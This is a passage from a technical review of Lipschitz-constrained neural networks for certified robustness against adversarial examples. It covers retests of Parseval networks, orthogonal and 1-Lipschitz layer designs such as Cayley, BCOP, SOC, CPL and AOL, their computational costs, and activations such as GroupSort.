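Cisse and colleagues chose a single-step attack partly because its adversarial examples transfer between networks, so it reasonably approximates an attacker who does not know the network. A defence meant for security has to withstand an attacker who knows the network, can take many steps and can adapt the attack to the defence.

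*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian and Wegman, 2018) shows how much extra attack steps can matter. One of its tests uses the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, with perturbations of L2 norm up to 3. Accuracy was 91.7% when the attack was limited to 100 iterations, 51.5% at 1,000 and 7.6% at a million. The model had been trained against L-infinity attacks, not L2 ones, but a tester who stopped after 100 iterations would still have greatly overestimated its robustness to L2 attacks.

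Qian and Wegman also recall that when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined eight recent defences in 2018, only the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues survived strong attacks. A common failure is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Parseval training has no obvious way of causing this, since it only changes the weights. The worry about the 2017 results is instead that a longer search would have found many more adversarial examples.

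### Retests with stronger attacks

Tsuzuku and colleagues ran the closest retest. They trained the same kind of 16-layer network on SVHN, with the same β of 0.0001, and attacked it with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction. The Parseval network did slightly worse than an ordinary network with weight decay at every size:

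| L2 norm of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.31% | 98.30% |
| 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% |

A rough conversion lets us compare these figures with the 2017 ones. For SVHN, Cisse and colleagues only divided the pixel values by 255. If the root mean square of those values is about 0.5, an image has an L2 norm of about 28, and a perturbation at 33 dB has a norm of about 0.6. The Parseval network kept 88% accuracy under a single gradient-sign step of that size, but only 18% under the Carlini–Wagner attack with a norm of 0.5. This is partly because a gradient-sign step changes every pixel, which is inefficient when the L2 norm is limited. Even so, accuracy depended far more on the attack than on whether the network used Parseval training or weight decay.

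Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) report a more favourable result in *Deep Defense*, which proposes a rival training method. They fine-tuned two CIFAR-10 networks with Parseval training and attacked them with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 0.01 in the L-infinity norm. Accuracy rose from 21.34% to 27.91% for one network and from 34.41% to 36.59% for the other, so Parseval training still gave some benefit against a multi-step attack. Their own method reached 45.05% and 51.07%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, Parseval training made almost no difference to one network's accuracy (1.19% against 1.18%) and lowered the other's from 26.17% to 23.06%.

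Yan and colleagues found that Parseval training helped less against single gradient-sign steps as the perturbation grew. For each network, they set a reference perturbation size at which half of the test pictures fooled their own defence. At half that size, Parseval training raised the first CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 37.84% to 50.43%. At the full size, it lowered that network's accuracy from 23.85% to 22.13% and the second network's from 33.56% to 17.74%.

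This may be a harsh test of Parseval training, because fine-tuning starts from an ordinary network that has already been trained. With a β of only 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, the weights may have had too little time to become orthonormal.

The evidence is stronger for the accuracy gain on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which Lassance and colleagues confirmed for their 18-layer network over ten random seeds. They also tested robustness to single gradient-sign steps and to DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary. The most robust networks in both tests combined Parseval training with the researchers' own penalty, which limits how much the distances between classes change from layer to layer.

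A follow-up, *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019), tested the same networks on 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption. Parseval training reduced the average error only from 31.6% to 30.5%. It also reduced the error on unaltered pictures from 11.9% to 10.2%, so corruption added slightly more errors to the Parseval network (20.3 points) than to the ordinary one (19.7). An adversarially trained network from another paper averaged 18.8% error on the corrupted pictures, though it was larger and had trained with extra data augmentation.

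Other comparisons are indirect. Qian and Wegman could not obtain Parseval networks to test, but judged from published results that they were much less robust than adversarially trained ones. As a rough proxy, they removed features that Parseval networks lack from their own Lipschitz-bounded network. Under a 1,000-iteration attack with perturbations of L2 norm up to 3, the complete MNIST network kept 20.3% accuracy. Removing a loss term that rewards large margins cut this to 8.9%, and replacing the pooling layers with ordinary ones cut it to 9.9%. Parseval networks also treat their weights differently, so these figures are only weak evidence of how robust they are.

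In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2021) reviewed the 2017 table and described the improvement as slight in most cases and negative in some. They left Parseval training out of their experiments because its correction acts on a reshaped kernel and may not control the norm of the convolution itself. The closest method they tried was singular value clipping, which limits the convolution's singular values directly. They attacked four CIFAR-10 networks using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255. Limiting the singular values to one raised accuracy from 37.0% to 41.7% for one network, left another almost unchanged, and lowered the other two by six and eight points. At 4/255, every network they had trained with a penalty or ceiling on layer norms had close to zero accuracy.

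### What the constraint left out

Tsuzuku and colleagues blame part of the weak result on batch normalization, which can cancel the constraint on the weights. They kept it in their Parseval network because they understood the 2017 networks to have used it. *Structural Robustness* makes the same criticism, citing the fact that the training loss can still approach zero under Parseval training. Some training images from different classes are so close together that a function with a small Lipschitz constant could not separate them sharply enough to reach such a low loss. Some of the network's steepness could come from the last layer, which Parseval training regularizes only with weight decay.

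Parseval training does not directly reward large margins, which a certificate needs as much as a small Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method puts both the constant and the margin into the loss, and includes batch normalization layers in the bound. On the SVHN test, their network kept 55.11% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5, three times the Parseval figure, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 96.38%. They also certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. They could not certify radii that large for the Parseval network or the other networks they compared.

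## How can every layer be held to a Lipschitz constant of one?

A designer can impose a Lipschitz constraint through the loss, the parameters or the optimiser, and Brau and colleagues classify ten years of designs by this choice. Parseval training uses the loss and satisfies the constraint only approximately.

Most later designs compute a layer's weights W from a free matrix θ with a fixed formula, W = Φ(θ), and gradient descent adjusts θ. If every matrix that Φ can produce has a spectral norm of at most one, the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any θ, and the training loop needs no changes. A smaller group of designs changes the optimiser instead, so that the weights start orthogonal and stay orthogonal after each update.

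### Dividing by the spectral norm

The simplest formula divides a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced this technique in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilise training rather than to improve robustness. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant made the training, which is often unstable, steadier.

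Computing every singular value at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest one by power iteration. This starts with a random vector u and repeats two steps:

v ← θᵀu / ‖θᵀu‖

u ← θv / ‖θv‖

The number uᵀθv then approximates the spectral norm. Each round multiplies the part of v along each principal direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, the part along the first direction grows relative to the second by a factor of 9/4 per round, or about 3,300 after ten rounds. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is enough if each step starts from the u stored at the previous one, as the technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) explains. The estimate approaches the true value from below, which is harmless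 in training but can invalidate a certificate.

For convolutions, Miyato and colleagues reshaped the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalised that matrix, although its spectral norm differs from the convolution's. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) runs power iteration on the convolution itself, replacing multiplication by θ with the convolution and multiplication by θᵀ with the transposed convolution.

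Spectral normalization gives a valid bound but shrinks many directions more than the bound requires. It divides the whole weight matrix by its largest singular value, so singular values of 3, 1 and 0.3 become 1, 0.33 and 0.1, and only one direction reaches the limit. A difference that falls in the middle direction of five such layers shrinks to 1/243 of its size. The network loses margin without a smaller Lipschitz constant to offset the loss, because the certificate formula still divides by 1. An orthogonal matrix has the same Lipschitz constant but preserves the size of differences in every direction.

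The same shrinkage slows learning. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposes of the weight matrices, so layers near the input receive very small gradients. Anil and colleagues identified this problem. Li and colleagues, who call it gradient norm attenuation, add that convolutional networks trained with a spectral norm constraint tend to lose expressive power as their smaller singular values vanish.

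Miyato and colleagues objected that a penalty for orthonormality "destroys the information about the spectrum", because it pushes all singular values to one, while dividing by the largest singular value preserves their relative sizes. Preserving them may well help a discriminator, but it is less useful in a certified classifier, because the certificate is calculated as though the network could stretch any direction by a factor of one, whether or not it does.

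### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

Several formulas turn an unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one for a dense layer, which connects every input to every output. Two of them start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which changes sign when transposed (Aᵀ = −A). Subtracting the transpose of any square matrix θ from θ gives such a matrix, A = θ − θᵀ. Skew-symmetric matrices are useful here because Ax is always perpendicular to x.

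The matrix exponential is the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

When A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. Geometrically, a point x moving with velocity Ax always moves at right angles to the line from the origin, so its distance from the origin never changes. Multiplying by exp(A) moves each point to where this motion would take it after one unit of time.

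The Cayley transform needs one matrix inverse instead of an infinite series:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For any vector x, Ax is perpendicular to x, so x + Ax and x − Ax have the same length by Pythagoras. Q maps the first to the second, so it preserves length. The inverse of I + A always exists, because x + Ax is at least as long as x and so is zero only when x is zero.

Suppose θ has rows (1, 0.7) and (0.2, 3). Then:

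1. A = θ − θᵀ has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The diagonal of θ has no effect.
2. I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
3. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
4. Multiplying I − A by the inverse gives Q, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

Q sends the vector (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2). The squared length is 4 + 1 = 5 before and 0.16 + 4.84 = 5 after. Q rotates vectors by about 53 degrees, while exp(A) for the same A rotates them by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

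The Cayley transform and the exponential produce only rotations, so neither can produce the orthogonal matrices that give mirror images. Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley transform also cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some direction, such as a half turn in the plane. In the 2×2 case, its angle approaches 180 degrees only as the entries of A grow without limit. The exponential gives a half turn when the off-diagonal entries of A are π and −π.

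A third formula takes the polar factor of θ, the nearest orthogonal matrix, which is also the limit of the Björck iteration:

W = θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2)

If θ = USVᵀ, then θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) equals UVᵀ. The LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) layer computes the inverse square root with ten rounds of a Newton iteration. An alternative that needs less computation uses the Cholesky factorisation, which writes θᵀθ as LLᵀ with L lower triangular. The matrix θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹ then has orthonormal columns, because its transpose times itself is L⁻¹LLᵀ(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. This is generally not the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ, but the constraint doesn't require it to be.

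BRO, or block reflector orthogonal layers, use mirror images instead:

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

θ has fewer columns than rows. The product θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of θ. Subtracting this projection twice from the vector reverses the part inside that space and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. If θ is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), and it sends (2, 1) to (0.4, −2.2). A square invertible θ would be useless because its columns span the whole space, so W would always be −I.

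Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, give up exact orthogonality to avoid inverses and iterations. Their AOL layer divides each column of θ by its own number:

column i of W = column i of θ / √rᵢ

where rᵢ adds up the absolute inner products of column i with every column, including itself. To see why this works, write gᵢⱼ for the inner product of columns i and j. For any vector y, the squared length of θy is the sum of all terms gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ. Each term is at most |gᵢⱼ|(yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2, so the total is at most the sum of rᵢyᵢ². Dividing the columns by √rᵢ amounts to setting yᵢ = xᵢ/√rᵢ, and the bound becomes the squared length of x.

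AOL and spectral normalization give different results on a matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 0.5. Spectral normalization gives singular values of 1 and 0.17, while AOL divides each column by its own length and gives 1 and 1. However, AOL does not correct the angles between columns. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both r values are 1.6, and the singular values after rescaling are 1 and 0.5. Training can remove this shrinkage by making the columns closer to perpendicular, and Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices do end up close to orthogonal.

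### Why convolutions are harder

The matrix that represents a whole convolution is usually far too large for these formulas. On a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. Nearly all of its four billion entries are zeros, and the rest repeat the 36,864 weights in a 3 × 3 kernel.

Orthogonalising only the small reshaped kernel, as Parseval training does, does not guarantee that a convolution has a Lipschitz constant of one. The kernel (1, 1)/√2 has length one, but it multiplies a constant signal by √2 and reduces the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 to zero. The rows of the convolution's full matrix are shifted copies of the kernel, and neighbouring copies overlap. Here (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 1)/√2 have an inner product of 1/2, so they are not perpendicular. An orthogonal convolution needs every kernel row to be perpendicular to all shifted copies of itself and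 of the other rows.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution whose window wraps around the edges of the image preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and may flip its sign, so a more expressive orthogonal convolution has to mix channels.

BCOP, the block convolution orthogonal parameterization of Li and colleagues, builds orthogonal convolutions from shifts. Let P be a matrix that projects each pixel's list of channel values onto a subspace learned in training, so that I − P gives the perpendicular remainder. A kernel of width two with the entries P and I − P leaves one part of every pixel in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. If P keeps the first of two channels, for example, the first channel stays where it is and the second shifts by one pixel.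 The two parts that end up at each position are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Since each part of each input pixel appears exactly once in the output, the total length doesn't change.

A k × k kernel combines k − 1 horizontal steps of this kind, k − 1 vertical ones and one orthogonal matrix that acts on the channels alone. A 3 × 3 kernel therefore has five matrices to orthogonalise during training. The steps merge into a single ordinary kernel, so the finished layer runs as fast as any other convolution.

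BCOP cannot learn the dimension of the subspace by gradient descent, because the dimension is a whole number and gradient descent moves in small steps. Li and colleagues prove that one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with n channels and kernel width K form 2(K − 1)n + 2 disconnected pieces, or 258 for 64 channels and width three. Training cannot leave the piece it starts in, so BCOP fixes the dimension at half the number of channels. With twice as many channels, this one piece can represent every convolution that the construction could produce with any choice of dimensions, but it needs four times as many parameters. BCOP still cannot represent some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

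Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, carry the matrix exponential over to kernels. Transposing a convolution's large matrix corresponds to flipping the kernel and swapping its input and output channels. Subtracting that transposed kernel from the original gives a kernel L whose large matrix is skew-symmetric. With one channel and width three, L always has the form (−a, 0, a). Their layer, SOC, applies L repeatedly:

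output = x + L∗x + L∗L∗x/2 + L∗L∗L∗x/6 + …

The full series is exactly orthogonal, but a computer can sum only finitely many terms. Singla and Feizi prove that the error after k terms is at most Nᵏ/k!, where N is the spectral norm of the skew-symmetric convolution. With N at most 1.8 and twelve terms, the error is below 0.0000025. The factorial makes this bound shrink quickly as terms are added, provided that the layer first scales L down to keep N small. In a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, SOC took 54.6% less training time than BCOP and had about four percentage points higher certified accuracy.

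A third approach makes a convolution orthogonal one frequency at a time. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves and, with suitable scaling, preserves lengths. A convolution with wrap-around edges can change a wave's strength and phase in each channel but not its frequency, so it multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a separate small complex matrix. The convolution is orthogonal if all these matrices are unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal.

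Any formula for dense layers can then be applied at each frequency. Trockman and Kolter did this with the Cayley transform, LOT uses the polar factor, and BRO uses block reflections. But the corrected kernel usually spreads across the whole image. For example, the kernel (1, 1)/√2 amplifies the constant wave by √2 and nearby frequencies by a little less, and no small kernel can correct every frequency exactly. Brau and colleagues explain that these layers avoid full-size kernels by multiplying in frequency space, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training.

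A whole classifier also has to change resolution and the number of channels. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) add channels filled with zeros, drop channels they no longer need, and rearrange each 2 × 2 patch of pixels into one pixel with four times as many channels, so they don't have to constrain any rectangular kernels. Dropping channels can reduce the distance between two inputs, and the other two operations preserve it.

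### Residual layers with a bound built in

The convex potential layer, or CPL, keeps the direct path of a residual block at full strength, unlike the weighted average in Parseval networks, and subtracts a carefully scaled term so that the Lipschitz bound stays at one. It comes from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) and has the form

output = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

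where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and σ is a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, that never decreases and never has a slope above one.

To see why the constant is at most one, take two inputs that differ by d. Let u = Wd be the difference before σ is applied, and s the difference after.

1. Each entry of s equals the matching entry of u times some number between 0 and 1, because of the limits on the slope of σ. So the squared length of s is at most the inner product s · u.
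2. The outputs differ by d − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀs. Its squared length is ‖d‖² − (4/‖W‖²)(s · u) + (4/‖W‖⁴)‖Wᵀs‖².
3. Multiplying by Wᵀ stretches s by at most ‖W‖, so the last term is at most (4/‖W‖²)‖s‖².
4. By step 1, that is no more than the term subtracted in step 2. The outputs therefore differ by at most ‖d‖.

The minus sign is essential because a plus sign would make the middle term add to the length. The factor of 2 is the largest for which the argument works. If the input is a single number x, with W = 1, b = 0 and the ReLU as the activation, the layer computes −|x|, whose slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. A CPL layer can therefore change slope abruptly without shrinking small differences between inputs.

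CPL needs power iteration to find ‖W‖. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) observes that existing 1-Lipschitz layers were derived in very different ways, and proposes a new layer, SLL. It has the same form as CPL but replaces the single factor 1/‖W‖² with a separate factor for each hidden unit, computed as in AOL. This avoids power iteration, and units with small weights are no longer scaled according to ‖W‖.

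The Sandwich layer puts the nonlinear function between two weight matrices and computes both from one Cayley transform:

output = √2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The layer as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, even though the factor √2 can let each half stretch its input. The appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* shows that, with the ReLU, Ψ only rescales b and could be left out. The paper omits Sandwich from its main results because the layer was hard to train. In the paper's convolutional network, the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last linear layer to 0.0000003 at the first convolution, so the early layers hardly learned.

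### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

In all of these designs, the formula Φ is part of the network, so training has to evaluate it on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. An optimiser that keeps W itself orthogonal makes Φ unnecessary.

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface within the space of all square matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves that surface. Suppose W starts as the 2×2 identity, and each update adds 0.1 times the current W rotated by a quarter turn. The first update is tangent to the surface, but it stretches every vector by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005. After a thousand such updates, W would stretch vectors by a factor of about 145.

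Optimisation on a manifold, the mathematical term for such a surface, splits the update into two parts. Let G be the ordinary gradient with respect to W:

1. Project the gradient. Compute S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2 and use WS in place of G. This removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface.
2. Step along the surface. Replace W with W · exp(−αS), where α is the learning rate.

S is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. If W is the identity and G has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the projection leaves rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). It discards the diagonal entries, which would have changed the lengths of vectors, and the update becomes a small rotation.

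Computing an exact exponential for every matrix at every step is slow. Hu and colleagues list faster ways to return to the surface, but the polar factor requires a singular value decomposition and the Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse. Another method lets the weights drift slightly and gradually pulls them back. LipNeXt takes advantage of the small learning rates used for large models. When αS is small, the first few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. SOC cannot rely on so few terms because its exponential has to produce the whole weight matrix, not just a small change to it.

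Small errors in orthogonality add up, so LipNeXt replaces each weight matrix with its polar factor once per epoch. The weights are exactly orthogonal only right after this replacement.

The method doesn't yet extend to convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues know of no update that acts directly on a k × k kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz, and they call its existence an open question. LipNeXt avoids the problem by combining orthogonal channel mixing with fixed shifts of the image.

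### What the layers cost

Papers that introduce new layers often compare them with older ones under different conditions. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, for instance, compares CPL with SOC and Cayley networks that have other architectures, because the layers were too different to swap. Prach and colleagues tested seven types of layer in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss, optimiser and training time on one A100 GPU. They chose a time limit because the training loss of Lipschitz networks falls so slowly that training to convergence is rarely possible.

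The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 25 million parameters (fewer for BCOP). The certified robust accuracy is for an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | Certified accuracy after 24 hours | Extra work at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 522 | 65.1% | a second convolution |
| AOL | 367 | 61.0% | none |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | a second convolution |
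| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | several more convolutions |
| BCOP | 94 | 60.5% | none |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.0% | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | 11 | 58.7% | Fourier transforms |

The differences in speed come mostly from the computation each layer performs on its weights. AOL compares every channel with every other, which takes about c³k⁴ multiplications for c channels and a k × k kernel. The convolution itself takes bs²c²k² for a batch of b images of size s × s. In the first block of this network, with 64 channels at full resolution and 256 images per batch, AOL's rescaling adds about 0.2% to the computation. In a later block, with 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, it takes slightly more computation than the convolution. The Cayley and LOT layers orthogonalise a separate matrix for each of about half the frequencies, so their computation also grows with image size.

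SOC and CPL instead do most of their extra computation on the images. SOC applied five terms of its series during training and twelve afterwards. An epoch took about three times as long as with ordinary convolutions. CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary network, despite its second convolution.

Memory limits some layers more than time does. LOT stores the results of every Newton round for the backward pass, and the largest LOT network, with 100 million parameters, did not fit into 80 gigabytes. A smaller batch would not have helped, because the stored results depend on the weights, not the images. After training, most of the layers need about as much memory as an ordinary convolution, but Cayley and LOT are again exceptions because they store their weights by frequency. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, Cayley stores about 57 times as many numbers as the kernel contains, and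 LOT stores twice as many as Cayley.

The ranking by accuracy depends on the dataset and the size of the network. A small LOT network reached 64.6% on CIFAR-10, well above a LOT network four times its size, because it completed about six times as many epochs. LOT also did best on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images, with 21.9% against 21.2% for SOC. On Imagenette, which has ten classes of 256 × 256 images, CPL led with 82.4%, BCOP and AOL reached about 80%, and SOC reached 78.4%. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the finished model has to be fast. However, CPL is sensitive to the initial weights, and some long training runs failed with numerical errors.

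These results complicate the case for exact orthogonality. Prach and colleagues found no evidence that gradients fade in deep networks built with AOL, CPL or SLL, even though these layers guarantee only that no direction stretches. CPL also beat three of the four layers in the table that were designed to be orthogonal. Training itself may favour near-orthogonal weights, which would make exact constraints unnecessary. Hu and colleagues report that all three layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of Lipschitz-based training.

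Prach and colleagues suggest that a layer's performance depends mostly on how easily it can leave its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this at any point in training, AOL and LOT start out that way, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. The best CIFAR-10 results roughly follow that order. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SLL reached only 18.8%, behind both AOL and LOT, so the explanation is incomplete at best. The comparison also used a single depth and a single batch size. Larger batches should favour layers that need a lot of computation on their weights, because that computation happens once per batch.

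Better software can also reduce the time and memory these layers need. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that collects many of them behind one programming interface. Its default convolution extends BCOP to kernels that skip pixels or treat groups of channels separately. Training with it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took at most 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions. The library also computes SOC's series once per update as an explicit kernel, instead of once for every input. This kernel is larger, so the speed gain is limited, but training needs much less memory.

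A layer that is 1-Lipschitz in theory may not be 1-Lipschitz in code. Tests for Orthogonium showed that the original version of one activation function lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its true constant was √2. Prach and colleagues excluded another orthogonal convolution, ECO, after finding that its published code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their network. One of their checks, which is easy to run on any model, tracks the variance of a batch, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their mean. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this variance, so a rise from one layer to the next indicates an error.

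## Which activations and losses produce large certified margins?

A Lipschitz constant of one limits how fast a network's scores can change, but if the scores change far more slowly than that limit, the margins and certified radii are small. For example, dividing AlexNet's scores by its layer bound of about 793,000 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, but would reduce a margin of 10 to 0.0000126.

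A large certified radius requires the scores to change at close to the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound allows as the input moves from one class to another. The usual activation functions make this hard to achieve, and the usual losses do little to encourage it.

### What ReLU discards

A two-class classifier needs only one score f, whose sign gives the prediction. If f is 1-Lipschitz, |f(x)| is a certified radius. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and those further than 1 from zero belong to the positive class. The ideal score is |x| − 1, because its absolute value equals the distance from x to the nearest boundary.

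A ReLU network can compute |x| with two hidden units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its weight matrices, the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each have a spectral norm of √2. The product of these norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by 2, but the true constant is 1. If a classifier uses the score |x| − 1, halving the score brings the bound down to 1. At x = 3, the halved score is 1, so the certified radius is 1, although the nearest decision boundary, at x = 1, is 2 away.

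A network with one hidden layer cannot compute the absolute value if its vectors of incoming and outgoing weights each have length at most one. When a hidden unit switches on or off, the slope of the output changes by the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of these products add up to at most one, but the slope of the absolute value changes by two, from −1 to 1.

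In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved a similar limit for ReLU networks of any depth in the L-infinity norm. Along a line, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, add up to at most twice the product of the layer norms. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product must be at least 2. For a zigzag with nine turns and slopes of 1 and −1, the total is 20, so the product must be at least 10, although the zigzag's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

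Huster and colleagues extend the limit to L2 by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its L-infinity norm. The column (1, −1) is a counterexample, with norms of √2 and 1. Anil and colleagues prove a theorem that covers the L2 case directly. Suppose a network's weight matrices have spectral norm at most one, and its activations act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slope at most one. If the network's gradient has length one almost everywhere, the network is linear.

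Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the activation's slope at every unit, so the gradient keeps its full length only if that slope is one at every unit that affects the output. A ReLU has slope one only when it is on, and a ReLU that is always on is linear. The sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, is worse because its slope never exceeds 1/4, as Luo and colleagues show. Five sigmoid layers with norm-one weights therefore pass on at most 1/1,024 of any difference between two inputs.

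Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict when they trained MNIST digit classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The ReLU networks reached only about 8, while networks with a different activation came much closer to 10. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLU units were on for every training image. Without the constraint, almost no unit was on for more than 40% of the images.

The layer-by-layer bound is part of the problem because it overestimates the Lipschitz constant of the two-unit network for |x|, which is one. Huster and colleagues also examined a method that bounds two layers jointly and gives |x| the correct constant. It certified more on MNIST than the product of norms did. But changing the activation is simpler, because the joint method needs a semidefinite program. The original version of the method also covers only one hidden layer, and its bounds are still loose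 for functions that oscillate.

### Sorting instead of discarding

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, which they call MaxMin (also known as MinMax), it replaces each pair (a, b) with the larger number followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the norm of both the signal and the gradient passed back through it. The activation is still nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

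MaxMin computes the absolute value at full slope:

1. Multiply x by the column (1, −1)/√2. For x = −3, this gives (−2.12, 2.12).
2. Sort the pair, which gives (2.12, −2.12).
3. Multiply by the row (1, −1)/√2, which gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of one, so the layer bound now matches the true Lipschitz constant. MaxMin can also stand in for ReLU, since sorting the pair (x, 0) and keeping the larger number gives ReLU(x). *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) describes Householder activations, which generalise MaxMin. They leave a vector unchanged on one side of a plane through the origin and reflect it across the plane on the other. If the plane is the line a = b, the reflection swaps the two numbers, which gives MaxMin.

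Anil and colleagues measured how much the activation matters by training networks on a task where the best 1-Lipschitz function is known. The network has to maximize the difference between its average output on one set of points and its average output on another. They chose the sets so that the best function is a cone with slope one, which achieves a difference of 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
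|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra depth helped ReLU networks only a little. Sorting all of a layer's activations did best here, but Anil and colleagues found that it was often harder to train than MaxMin. On MNIST, their MaxMin classifiers had higher accuracy on unaltered digits and larger margins than their ReLU classifiers.

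### Which functions can these networks represent?

Anil and colleagues also prove that MaxMin networks with constrained weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For L2 distance between inputs, every row of the first weight matrix must have length at most one, and the absolute values in every row of the later matrices must add up to at most one.

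The proof uses two properties of these networks. First, a single linear layer can take any two chosen values at any two inputs, provided the values are no further apart than the inputs. Second, another such network can compute the maximum or minimum of any two, by running them side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping one. A variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then shows that these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely.

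The theorem does not cover the networks that people train for L2 certificates, because those limit spectral norms rather than row sums. Running two networks side by side on the same input can break a spectral norm limit, since copying x into (x, x) multiplies its L2 norm by √2. Anil and colleagues left the spectral norm case open, though in practice they had found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. Their result for several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs, holds only in the L-infinity norm.

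The theorem also sets no limit on depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that nobody had proved such a result for networks of fixed depth, whereas the classical theorem for unconstrained networks needs only two layers.

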